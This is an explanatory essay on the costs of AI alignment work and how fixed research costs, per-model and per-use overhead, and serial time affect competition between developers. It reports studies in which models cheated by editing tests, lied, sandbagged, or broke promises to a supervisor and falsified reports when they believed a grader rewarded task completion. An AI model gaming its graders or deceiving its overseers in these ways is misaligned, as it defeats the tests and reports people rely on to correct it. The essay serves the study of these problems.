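*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes two scenarios for automated alignment research that differ in the same way. In one, every new generation needs a fixed amount of alignment work, and a 1,000% performance tax on the AI systems doing that work raises its cost from 1% to 11% of the development budget.

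Leike warns that this calculation works only if the performance tax on the next generation is not much higher than on the current one. Otherwise the taxes compound, because each generation helps to align its successor. If the computing needed for the same work tripled with each generation, its share of the development budget would rise from 11% to 33% and then 99%.

In the other scenario, a single solution works at every scale, so all that matters is whether humanity can raise enough money to find it in time. Suppose the search would cost $2 billion without any performance tax, and humanity could raise $300 billion. Even if the systems doing the research needed 100 times as much computing, the search would cost at most $200 billion, which humanity could still afford. With a starting cost of $5 billion, the same multiplier could raise the total to as much as $500 billion, which humanity could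 not.

Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable in automated alignment research, depending on how much work there is, because AI systems that do this research don't have to compete for customers as commercial chatbots do. Time matters more, because if alignment research can't keep up with capabilities, the alternative is to slow or pause AI progress, which Leike considers a very difficult coordination problem.

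### New training methods bring new failures

Since Leike described these scenarios, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. This offers some evidence about whether research costs recur. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that nobody could be sure beforehand that models would stay aligned under this training. Several early models trained this way had worrying faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on test cases, o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 frequently lied.

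In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research studied reward-seeking, a failure that may underlie some of this behaviour. A reward-seeking model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like an aligned one.

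To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then followed its own grader's supposed preference, the model was reward-seeking.

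The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
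|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Early in the run, when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled. Late in the run, the same belief multiplied the odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The team also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The grader's influence over these choices grew during the run, while the model's responses to conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little. The model was apparently becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

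This failure could raise the cost of alignment because the usual remedy, training on more examples that penalise the bad behaviour, may not work. A reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly scores as well as an aligned one, so more training may only teach it what graders reward. It can pass alignment tests for the same reason.

Detecting the problem also takes work on each model. To study the quotation marks and other coding choices, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each saved version of o3. They had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the results became reliable. If the method found nothing on a new model, a developer would not know whether the model was safe or the recipe needed more work, and so would have to repeat some of the research for each model.

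The evidence comes from only one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. It shows that training for capabilities can create reward-seeking, but not that later safety training would fail to remove it. On that question, Højmark and colleagues cite only preliminary evidence from an earlier study, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

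They did find a similar effect in two other models, which Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. The shift was 15 points in the cheating version of Kimi K2.5 and 2 in the original, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

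### Whether more varied training makes it worse

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explain why reward-seeking might grow as developers train on more kinds of tasks. Thinking about what the grader wants may earn a reward in many tasks, while a trick that works in only one task earns a reward only there. Each success makes the habit of thinking about the grader a little more likely in other tasks, so with enough variety it can become dominant even if it was very rare at the start. The model assumes that this habit transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One reader objected that reward-seeking may depend on those skills, in which case training would probably not favour it.

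Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. The researchers checked the framework against several training pipelines and models. The results are good support for how it accounts for changes in a trait, but they don't establish that reward-seeking will become dominant in the largest models.

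A trait can also spread when nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In simplified form, it is

change in a trait's average level = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and the flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.4. If training reinforced answers in proportion to their reward, the share of flattering answers would rise from 50% to 60% in one round, even if the grader never looked for flattery. In the paper's simplest simulation, traits became more common if they happened to correlate with high reward and less common if they correlated with low reward.

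If this is right, some alignment problems are a side effect of ordinary progress, because developers want varied training for the abilities it produces. But the same mathematics could make the problems easier to manage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related equation with one constant, which the developers estimated from a single training run. The equation used measurements taken before reinforcement learning began and predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. It also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. A developer that could make such predictions reliably would avoid some of the failed runs that now add to per-model overhead.

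There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can spread good traits. OpenAI trained a model on a small amount of data that rewarded honesty, openness to correction and similar behaviour in realistic conversations. The model did better on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks than a version trained with the same amount of computing. If that result holds for much larger models, one modest addition to training could prevent many failures. However, the benchmarks can't show whether the traits really spread, because a model that has only learned what graders like might also do well on them.

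Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that future models will have such motives. It cites inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that rewarding the behaviour does not teach the model to defy them. This technique would add very little per-model overhead, but Højmark and colleagues regard it as a partial fix that can still have unwanted effects.

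So far, developers seem to incur new research costs when they change how they train models, which they do less often than they release new models. Methods for aligning chat assistants did not prepare developers for every problem that came with large-scale reinforcement learning, but developers did not need a completely new approach for each later model. Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

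### The case for each form of cost

The case for fixed research cost is strongest around Cotton-Barratt's peak, when systems are already dangerous but nobody has fully worked out how to make them safe. Leike's single scalable solution is the extreme version of this case. Debate shows how such a solution might keep later costs down, since under its assumptions the number of human judgements per debate need not grow with the length of the work. The case depends on the method transferring to later generations and on funding being able to produce the discovery in time.

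Recurring overhead is the larger cost if alignment resembles computer security. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives some support for that comparison, arguing that models have become more aligned as their capabilities have grown, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) adds that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do, so developers will have to pay for new tests. Neither source estimates the cost. Overhead can outweigh research only if developers already have methods worth applying and those methods do not become much cheaper.

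If systems are used heavily, per-use overhead could become the largest part of alignment spending. Suppose a developer spends $500 billion building its systems and $1 trillion running them. Suppose also that alignment research costs $10 billion and applying it to the models costs 3% of the building budget, or $15 billion. If monitoring adds 10% to the running costs, it would cost $100 billion, or 80% of total alignment spending. If it adds 1%, it would cost $10 billion, the same as the research. Gooen argues that developers could limit expensive protection to fewer than 1% of tasks, so per-use overhead becoming the largest part also depends on dangerous actions being common or hard to identify in advance.

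Soares makes the strongest case for serial time. The argument assumes that some essential research needs many consecutive years and that faster AI researchers won't shorten it enough. Cotton-Barratt lists serial time as something the curves leave out, and notes that some safety work may be impossible until systems reach a certain level of capability. If capability spending grows from $10 billion to $50 billion in one year, but the necessary research takes three consecutive years from the start of that growth, the results arrive two years late. This is true even if the developer can easily afford a 23% tax, and only slower progress in capabilities would close the gap.

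This case fits Cotton-Barratt's peak better than it fits the long run, because a mature technology has no discoveries left to wait for. It is also compatible with the case for fixed research, since the same unfinished discovery can be both the largest expense and the slowest step.

### Whether there is a price at all

A more pessimistic view is that alignment has no price until someone finds a method that works. The formula F/C + v assumes that spending F produces such a method and that v is the cost of applying it. Before the discovery, v is undefined, and a developer that spends half its budget on alignment may end up with a system as dangerous as one that spent 5%. In Soares's toy model, for example, researchers who complete 99.6% of the work still can't align the system. Ruling out exploration hacking is a real example of a step that nobody yet knows how to do.

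This view is compatible with good behaviour in current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks more effort would make AI considerably safer. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports Greenblatt's estimate that international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%, and quotes Greenblatt's view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

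The contours in Cotton-Barratt's first post can represent both positions. They replace the single curve, and each shows the investment needed to keep risk below a certain level. The contours lie close together when people understand a problem well and need only some extra protection against accidents. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If Greenblatt is right, extra spending steadily lowers a developer's risk. On the pessimistic view, no amount of spending gets a developer to the low-risk contours until someone makes the missing discovery.

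Both could be right about different levels of risk. Greenblatt's 7% is the risk that might remain after a serious international effort, and it is far above what most people would accept from an aircraft or a power station. Society might be able to reduce the risk to 7% with methods that researchers can already foresee, and still have no way to reduce it to 0.1%.

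## How each kind of cost affects competition between developers

A developer may not use a working alignment method if the cost would drive customers to a rival. The competitive pressure depends on the kind of cost as well as its size.

Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, each sell 10 billion units of the same service at $1.00 a unit. The price just covers their costs, including a normal profit. Ash is considering alignment measures that Birch may not match.

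| Ash's alignment cost | Effect on Ash | Effect on Birch |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of research, which Ash pays for alone and publishes | 10 cents a unit | Nothing, if it copies the result |
| The same research, split equally | 5 cents a unit | 5 cents a unit |
| $1 billion of training data and tests for each model | 10 cents a unit, again with each model | Nothing, if it skips the work |
| 10% per-use overhead | Every unit costs $1.10 | Nothing, if it skips the work |
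| Six months of serial time | A four-month lead becomes a two-month deficit; a nine-month lead shrinks to three | It gains six months on Ash |

Ash pays $1 billion for the research and $1 billion for the per-use overhead over the first 10 billion units. Over the next 10 billion, it pays another $1 billion for the overhead and nothing more for the research.

### Waiting for a rival to pay for research

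Suppose the research would save each developer $700 million by preventing accidents. Together they would save $1.4 billion, so the research is worth its $1 billion cost. But if Ash pays alone, it loses $300 million, while Birch gains $700 million without paying. Each does better by waiting for the other to pay, so the research may never happen. If they split the cost evenly, each gains $200 million.

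*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that free-riding affects exploratory safety research, which has large upfront costs and benefits firms that did not pay for it. It makes an exception for small improvements to established techniques such as RLHF, which firms have refined extensively. As evidence of underspending on safety in general, it cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey result fits the argument but doesn't show that free-riding causes the underspending.

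Once Ash has spent the $1 billion on research, that spending no longer affects its price. If Ash charges $1.10 to recover the money, customers can go to Birch. If it charges $1.00, it covers the cost of each unit but never recovers the money. Competition therefore discourages Ash from starting the research. Once the research is done, though, Ash has no reason to stop using the method, because dropping it would not bring the money back.

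Birch can also adopt the published method cheaply. If making it work in Birch's own code costs $20 million in engineering, that adds a fifth of a cent to each unit.

Per-model overhead is harder to share, because Ash's test results apply only to Ash's model and Birch can't copy them. Once Ash has aligned and tested a model, that money is spent too and has no effect on the price. But Ash faces the same decision with its next model, and either developer can save $1 billion on each new release by skipping the work.

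### Why fixed costs favour large developers

Higher sales spread out a fixed cost, whether a developer pays it once or with every model, but not a per-use overhead.

| Units sold | $1 billion fixed cost, per unit | 10% overhead, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| 10 billion | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 1 billion | $1.00 | 10 cents |

The fixed cost doubles the smallest developer's cost per unit and hardly changes the largest developer's. Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan relies on the same arithmetic.

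Splitting research costs equally still leaves the smaller developer at a disadvantage. If two developers each pay half of a $1 billion research cost, one that sells 1 billion units pays 50 cents a unit, while one that sells 10 billion pays 5 cents. If they share the cost in proportion to sales, both pay about 9 cents. Publication helps small developers most, because they can use research they could never have afforded.

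Large developers also gain more from research that reduces per-use overhead, because the saving applies to more uses. If one of them keeps the improvement secret, developers no longer all have the same per-use cost, and the large developer gains another advantage from its size.

### Whether a 10% overhead drives customers away

If Ash has a 10% per-use overhead, it can charge $1.10 and risk losing customers, or keep charging $1.00 and lose 10 cents on every unit. Unlike the research cost, this overhead would end as soon as Ash switched off its monitor, so the temptation to do that lasts as long as Ash sells the service. If Birch has the same overhead, both can charge $1.10 and neither undercuts the other.

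In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Many business customers use models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a developer's model. These customers can switch developers easily, so a developer that is 10% more expensive could lose many of them in the long run.

Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. OpenAI launched it with cautious safety restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, had fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike warns that this is only a correlation because the products differed in several other ways. For example, people could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers.

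Later market data suggest that customers are less sensitive to price than Leike feared, at least in the short run. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, which should make switching especially easy. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated a much stronger response, with a 1% price rise reducing use by slightly more than 1%.

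If Ash raised its price to $1.10 and Birch did not, these estimates would imply the following sales:

| Fall in use for each 1% rise in price | Units Ash sells at $1.10 |
|---|---|
| About 0.06% (*State of AI*) | 9.94 billion |
| About 1.1% (Demirer and colleagues) | 9.0 billion |
| About 10% (hypothetical, with nearly identical products) | 3.9 billion |

The *State of AI* figure compares different models, and better models often cost more, so it probably understates the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues provide better evidence because they looked at daily price differences between companies that serve the same model, though they could not rule out every other influence on use. Neither figure measures the long-run effect of price, which was Leike's concern.

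Demirer and colleagues also found that models anyone can download were about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet they handled less than 30% of the text on OpenRouter. More than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one model. A developer can therefore probably survive a 10% overhead if customers already prefer its model. A company that serves the same downloadable model as 20 competitors has much less protection.

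Customers switch when a better model appears. In the same data, the leading model usually led for only a few months. A developer could therefore lose more customers by releasing a less capable model, or releasing it late, than by charging a slightly higher price. Gooen's proposal to concentrate expensive protection on a few dangerous actions would reduce the price difference but would not help with a late release.

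### Whether a lead makes delay affordable

A six-month delay puts Ash behind Birch if Ash's lead was four months, but not if it was nine. If both developers wait six months, their order doesn't change. A developer can therefore take the serial time it needs without falling behind if it has a long enough lead, or if a rule such as Amodei's proposed waiting period binds every serious competitor.

The effect also depends on how the six months are spent. If Ash spends them on research and publishes the result, Birch can skip both the wait and the expense, and Ash's nine-month lead shrinks to three months. If the six months are for tests on each model and Birch runs them too, Birch spends the same time when its own model is ready, and Ash regains its nine-month lead.

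First place may not be all that matters, however. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a contest in which each month of lead improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize but never guarantees it. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies the odds by 2.5. With two developers and the same setting, Ash's chances would be:

| Ash's original lead | Chance of the prize without delay | Chance after a six-month delay |
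|---|---|---|
| Four months | 57% | 46% |
| Nine months | 66% | 56% |

Ash loses about 11 percentage points from the delay in either case. A long lead greatly reduces the loss from waiting only when the first to arrive takes nearly everything. Gan set the value of a lead so that three competing laboratories would spend half their computing on capabilities research, and did not measure that value in a real market.

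In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how a leader might choose to wait even when no rule requires it. In their model, two firms develop AI while the highest safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm exceeds that level, it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. The firms cannot buy faster safety progress, so in effect safety takes serial time.

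Suppose we measure capability in months of full-speed development, and the safe level rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability. If Ash is three months above the safe level, it has to pause for six months while safety catches up. If its rival Birch starts nine months behind Ash, it is still three months behind when the pause ends. If Birch starts four months behind, it draws level after four months. Birch would not then overtake Ash in what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing equilibrium, where both firms would pause for the remaining two months because going further could end their own profits too.

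This restraint depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that secretly keeps going can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

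People may behave worse than this when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind their opponent were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to the opponent's previous choice. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how a large company makes decisions, but it suggests that if Ash waits alone and ends up two months behind, it may be tempted to skip tests on its next model.

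A common rule removes much of that pressure. In Gan's main scenario, a competing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces risk 33 times as much as it would have to under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the prize. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. The 75% is an assumption from another group's scenario, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages.

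Rules on safety spending do not necessarily slow the race between developers. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development or set penalties. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25% reduces the risk from 75% to 53.6%. The risk would fall further if the laboratories did not respond to the extra safety by developing faster.

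### Compute prices and safety spending

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. They ask whether a government or a cloud company could make the race safer by changing the price of compute.

The model has two production formulas:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute a developer uses for performance, p, and for safety, s. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance rise with compute. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so if s is 9, there is a 90% chance that it does not.

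The exponent θ represents the safety tax in the model. When θ is above zero, more capable systems are harder to make safe. This is different from an alignment tax expressed as a percentage of cost, so Ash's 10% overhead does not correspond to any particular value of θ.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if no disaster happens, and a disaster harms every developer. Any developer can cause a disaster in the basic version of the model, but only the winner can cause one in an alternative version.

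The effect of cheaper compute depends on whether safety or performance benefits more. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples both kinds of spending. Performance doubles, and the odds of avoiding a disaster change as follows:

| θ | Change in the odds of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rise by about 40% |
| 1 | No change |
| 2 | Fall by half |

Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, a higher compute price makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β, which equals 1 in this example. If capable systems are hard enough to make safe, a higher price helps because developers cut back on performance more than on safety.

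The model also allows prices to differ between developers. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can then afford to spend heavily on safety and its rivals can hardly compete. A modest subsidy can make things worse if it brings the developers closer together or pushes a trailing developer to cut corners. When θ is high, subsidising the more productive developer is usually better than subsidising its weaker rival.

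Even a subsidy for the more safety-conscious developer can backfire, because its rival may take more risks to keep up. In the version where only the winner can cause a disaster, this subsidy is not reliably the better choice unless the rival greatly underestimates how hard safety is. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising and suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

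Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they tested their claims on a computer with many combinations of values. Their results are patterns in those tests, not mathematical proofs. In the model, developers make all their decisions once and simultaneously, so it does not include leads or serial time.

The model's treatment of safety costs is a more serious limit here. Each developer bears its own safety costs, and the formulas don't account for one developer using what another has learned. The model therefore fits training and testing for a particular AI model much better than it fits a published discovery.

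Even in the basic version, Ash has a reason to share a safety method with Birch if Birch can cause a disaster that destroys Ash's prize. Sharing the method would raise Ash's expected payoff, provided it made Birch safer without improving Birch's performance. But Birch might respond by moving compute from safety to performance, which would reduce the benefit to Ash.

### Models in which safety work benefits other firms

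In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider whose safety work benefits several competing customers. The customers might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give people bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A safer model saves every agency money, but the provider bargains with each agency over the fee and receives only part of the saving.

For example, suppose $100 million of safety work would save ten agencies $15 million each, or $150 million in total. If the provider can collect only 60% of that, or $90 million, it will not do the work. Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest for this reason, while competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on their own safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. It also has only one provider, so it doesn't include benefits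 that pass between developers like Ash and Birch.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can use all safety progress and neither pays for it, so free-riding cannot occur. Gan instead considers laboratories that immediately publish all their findings about capabilities. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would take into account the full risk that its research adds. In Gan's model, the laboratories slow down as much as they would under a common rule. This result depends on complete and immediate publication, and Gan notes that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals.

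Better safety research has a smaller effect in Gan's model because the laboratories would still race each other. If safety work became 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. The laboratories would then speed up, raising the risk to 66% and leaving about three quarters of the benefit.

None of these models includes rival developers who choose how much to spend on safety research that all of them can use. The models support separate parts of the argument about free-riding, but they don't show how much research Ash and Birch would pay for.

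### What developers share and what they keep

Developers share some alignment research. Competitors learned about the work on InstructGPT and on cheaper classifiers from published papers, and Anthropic released the code and benchmarks from its August study of automated researchers.

OpenAI has also released tests that measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from the model's written reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI wants other developers to be able to report the same measurements. The release includes most of the test datasets and the code that calculates the score.

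It also includes a correction that could spare competitors a mistake. One test had appeared to show that when a model deliberately performed badly, it became harder to monitor late in training. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped performing badly on purpose, so the test was largely measuring random noise. A developer that uses the new code can detect the problem without rediscovering it.

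The release sharply reduces the fixed research cost for competitors, but much of the per-model overhead remains. OpenAI left out tests that use private or restricted data. Its example of how to run the rest uses simulated model answers, and OpenAI does not plan to support the example. A competitor still has to build a working system and then run the tests on each new model.

Developers keep other research secret. The LessWrong post *On closed-door AI safety research*, which draws on public accounts and conversations with current and former employees, cites a former OpenAI employee's account that much of the company's safety work remains unpublished. Two Anthropic researchers said their company publishes safety work fairly freely but weighs the benefits against the effort and other drawbacks. The post expresses confidence that leading developers withhold some safety research, but much less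 confidence about why. Lack of time, or results too minor to be worth writing up, may explain most of the withholding.

Developers can also delay publishing research for commercial reasons. The post cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If Ash delayed an alignment method that long, Birch would have to wait six months or pay to develop its own. The reported embargo was not specifically about safety, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment research.

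Self-driving cars are a better-documented case. A 2025 study described in the post found that companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The comparison with AI is imperfect because buyers already care about a car's safety and regulators can keep unsafe cars off the road. AI developers may therefore have less to gain commercially from keeping safety methods secret.

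Some alignment methods also make models more capable. RLHF is the clearest example, since it turned language models into useful products. One commenter on the post suggests that developers may not want to publish work on scalable oversight for the same reason. A method for supervising difficult work can also train a model to do that work better, so if Ash published one, Birch's product might become stronger as well as safer. Other findings, such as ways to defeat safeguards, could help people misuse models.

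A competitor may also ignore free research if using it would raise running costs or delay a release. If Ash publishes a monitoring method that adds 10% to the cost of each use, Birch saves the $1 billion research cost but still has to decide whether to pay the overhead.

### Whether customers will pay for alignment

Alignment can also make a product more valuable. Leike reports that OpenAI's contractors and most of its customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. A developer that skipped this work to save money would have lost customers.

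Suppose one unit in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the customer $100, an average of 10 cents a unit. If Ash's monitor prevents 60% of these errors, it is worth 6 cents a unit to the customer. Ash can charge $1.06 and recover most of its 10-cent overhead. If the monitor prevents every error, Ash can recover all of it.

Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe. A one in 10 trillion chance of a $1 trillion disaster also costs an average of 10 cents a unit. But nearly all of that harm would fall on other people, so a customer who considers only its own losses would pay almost nothing to prevent it.

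*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the same distinction, predicting that competition will encourage work on frequent problems such as hallucination, because reliable products sell better, but not on rare catastrophes. Even for frequent problems, competition helps only if customers can tell which product is better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with medicines, which companies must test extensively for safety before selling them, and where doctors and insurers prefer proven products. AI customers find safety hard to judge and may choose the more capable model.

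Regulators can offset some of the cost difference. If Birch had to pay at least 10 cents a unit in fines or compensation for selling an unmonitored service, it would gain nothing by undercutting Ash. If the law required both to have a monitor, both could charge $1.10. Voluntary commitments are less certain to have this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited.

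Compulsory insurance could also reduce free-riding on research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that AI developers could be required to join a common insurer, which would set minimum safety standards and pay for research that benefits all its members. If the insurer charged Ash and Birch 5 cents on each unit, it could pay for the $1 billion project, and neither developer could gain by waiting for the other to fund it.

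The proposal has a precedent in American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant owners realised that one careless company could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up an organisation to inspect plants and share good practices, and a mutual insurer later made membership a condition of coverage. But the owners acted only after the accident, and a government regulator could still revoke their licences. Insurers are also unlikely to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they cover.

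Some developers have asked for rules that would bind their rivals too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports, and it allowed the state attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI supported a less demanding version.

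Rules like these reduce the advantage of skipping tests, but the fixed cost of testing burdens small developers most. Tsoy finds that minimum safety requirements increase safety spending but that strict ones also reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive a provider out of the market.
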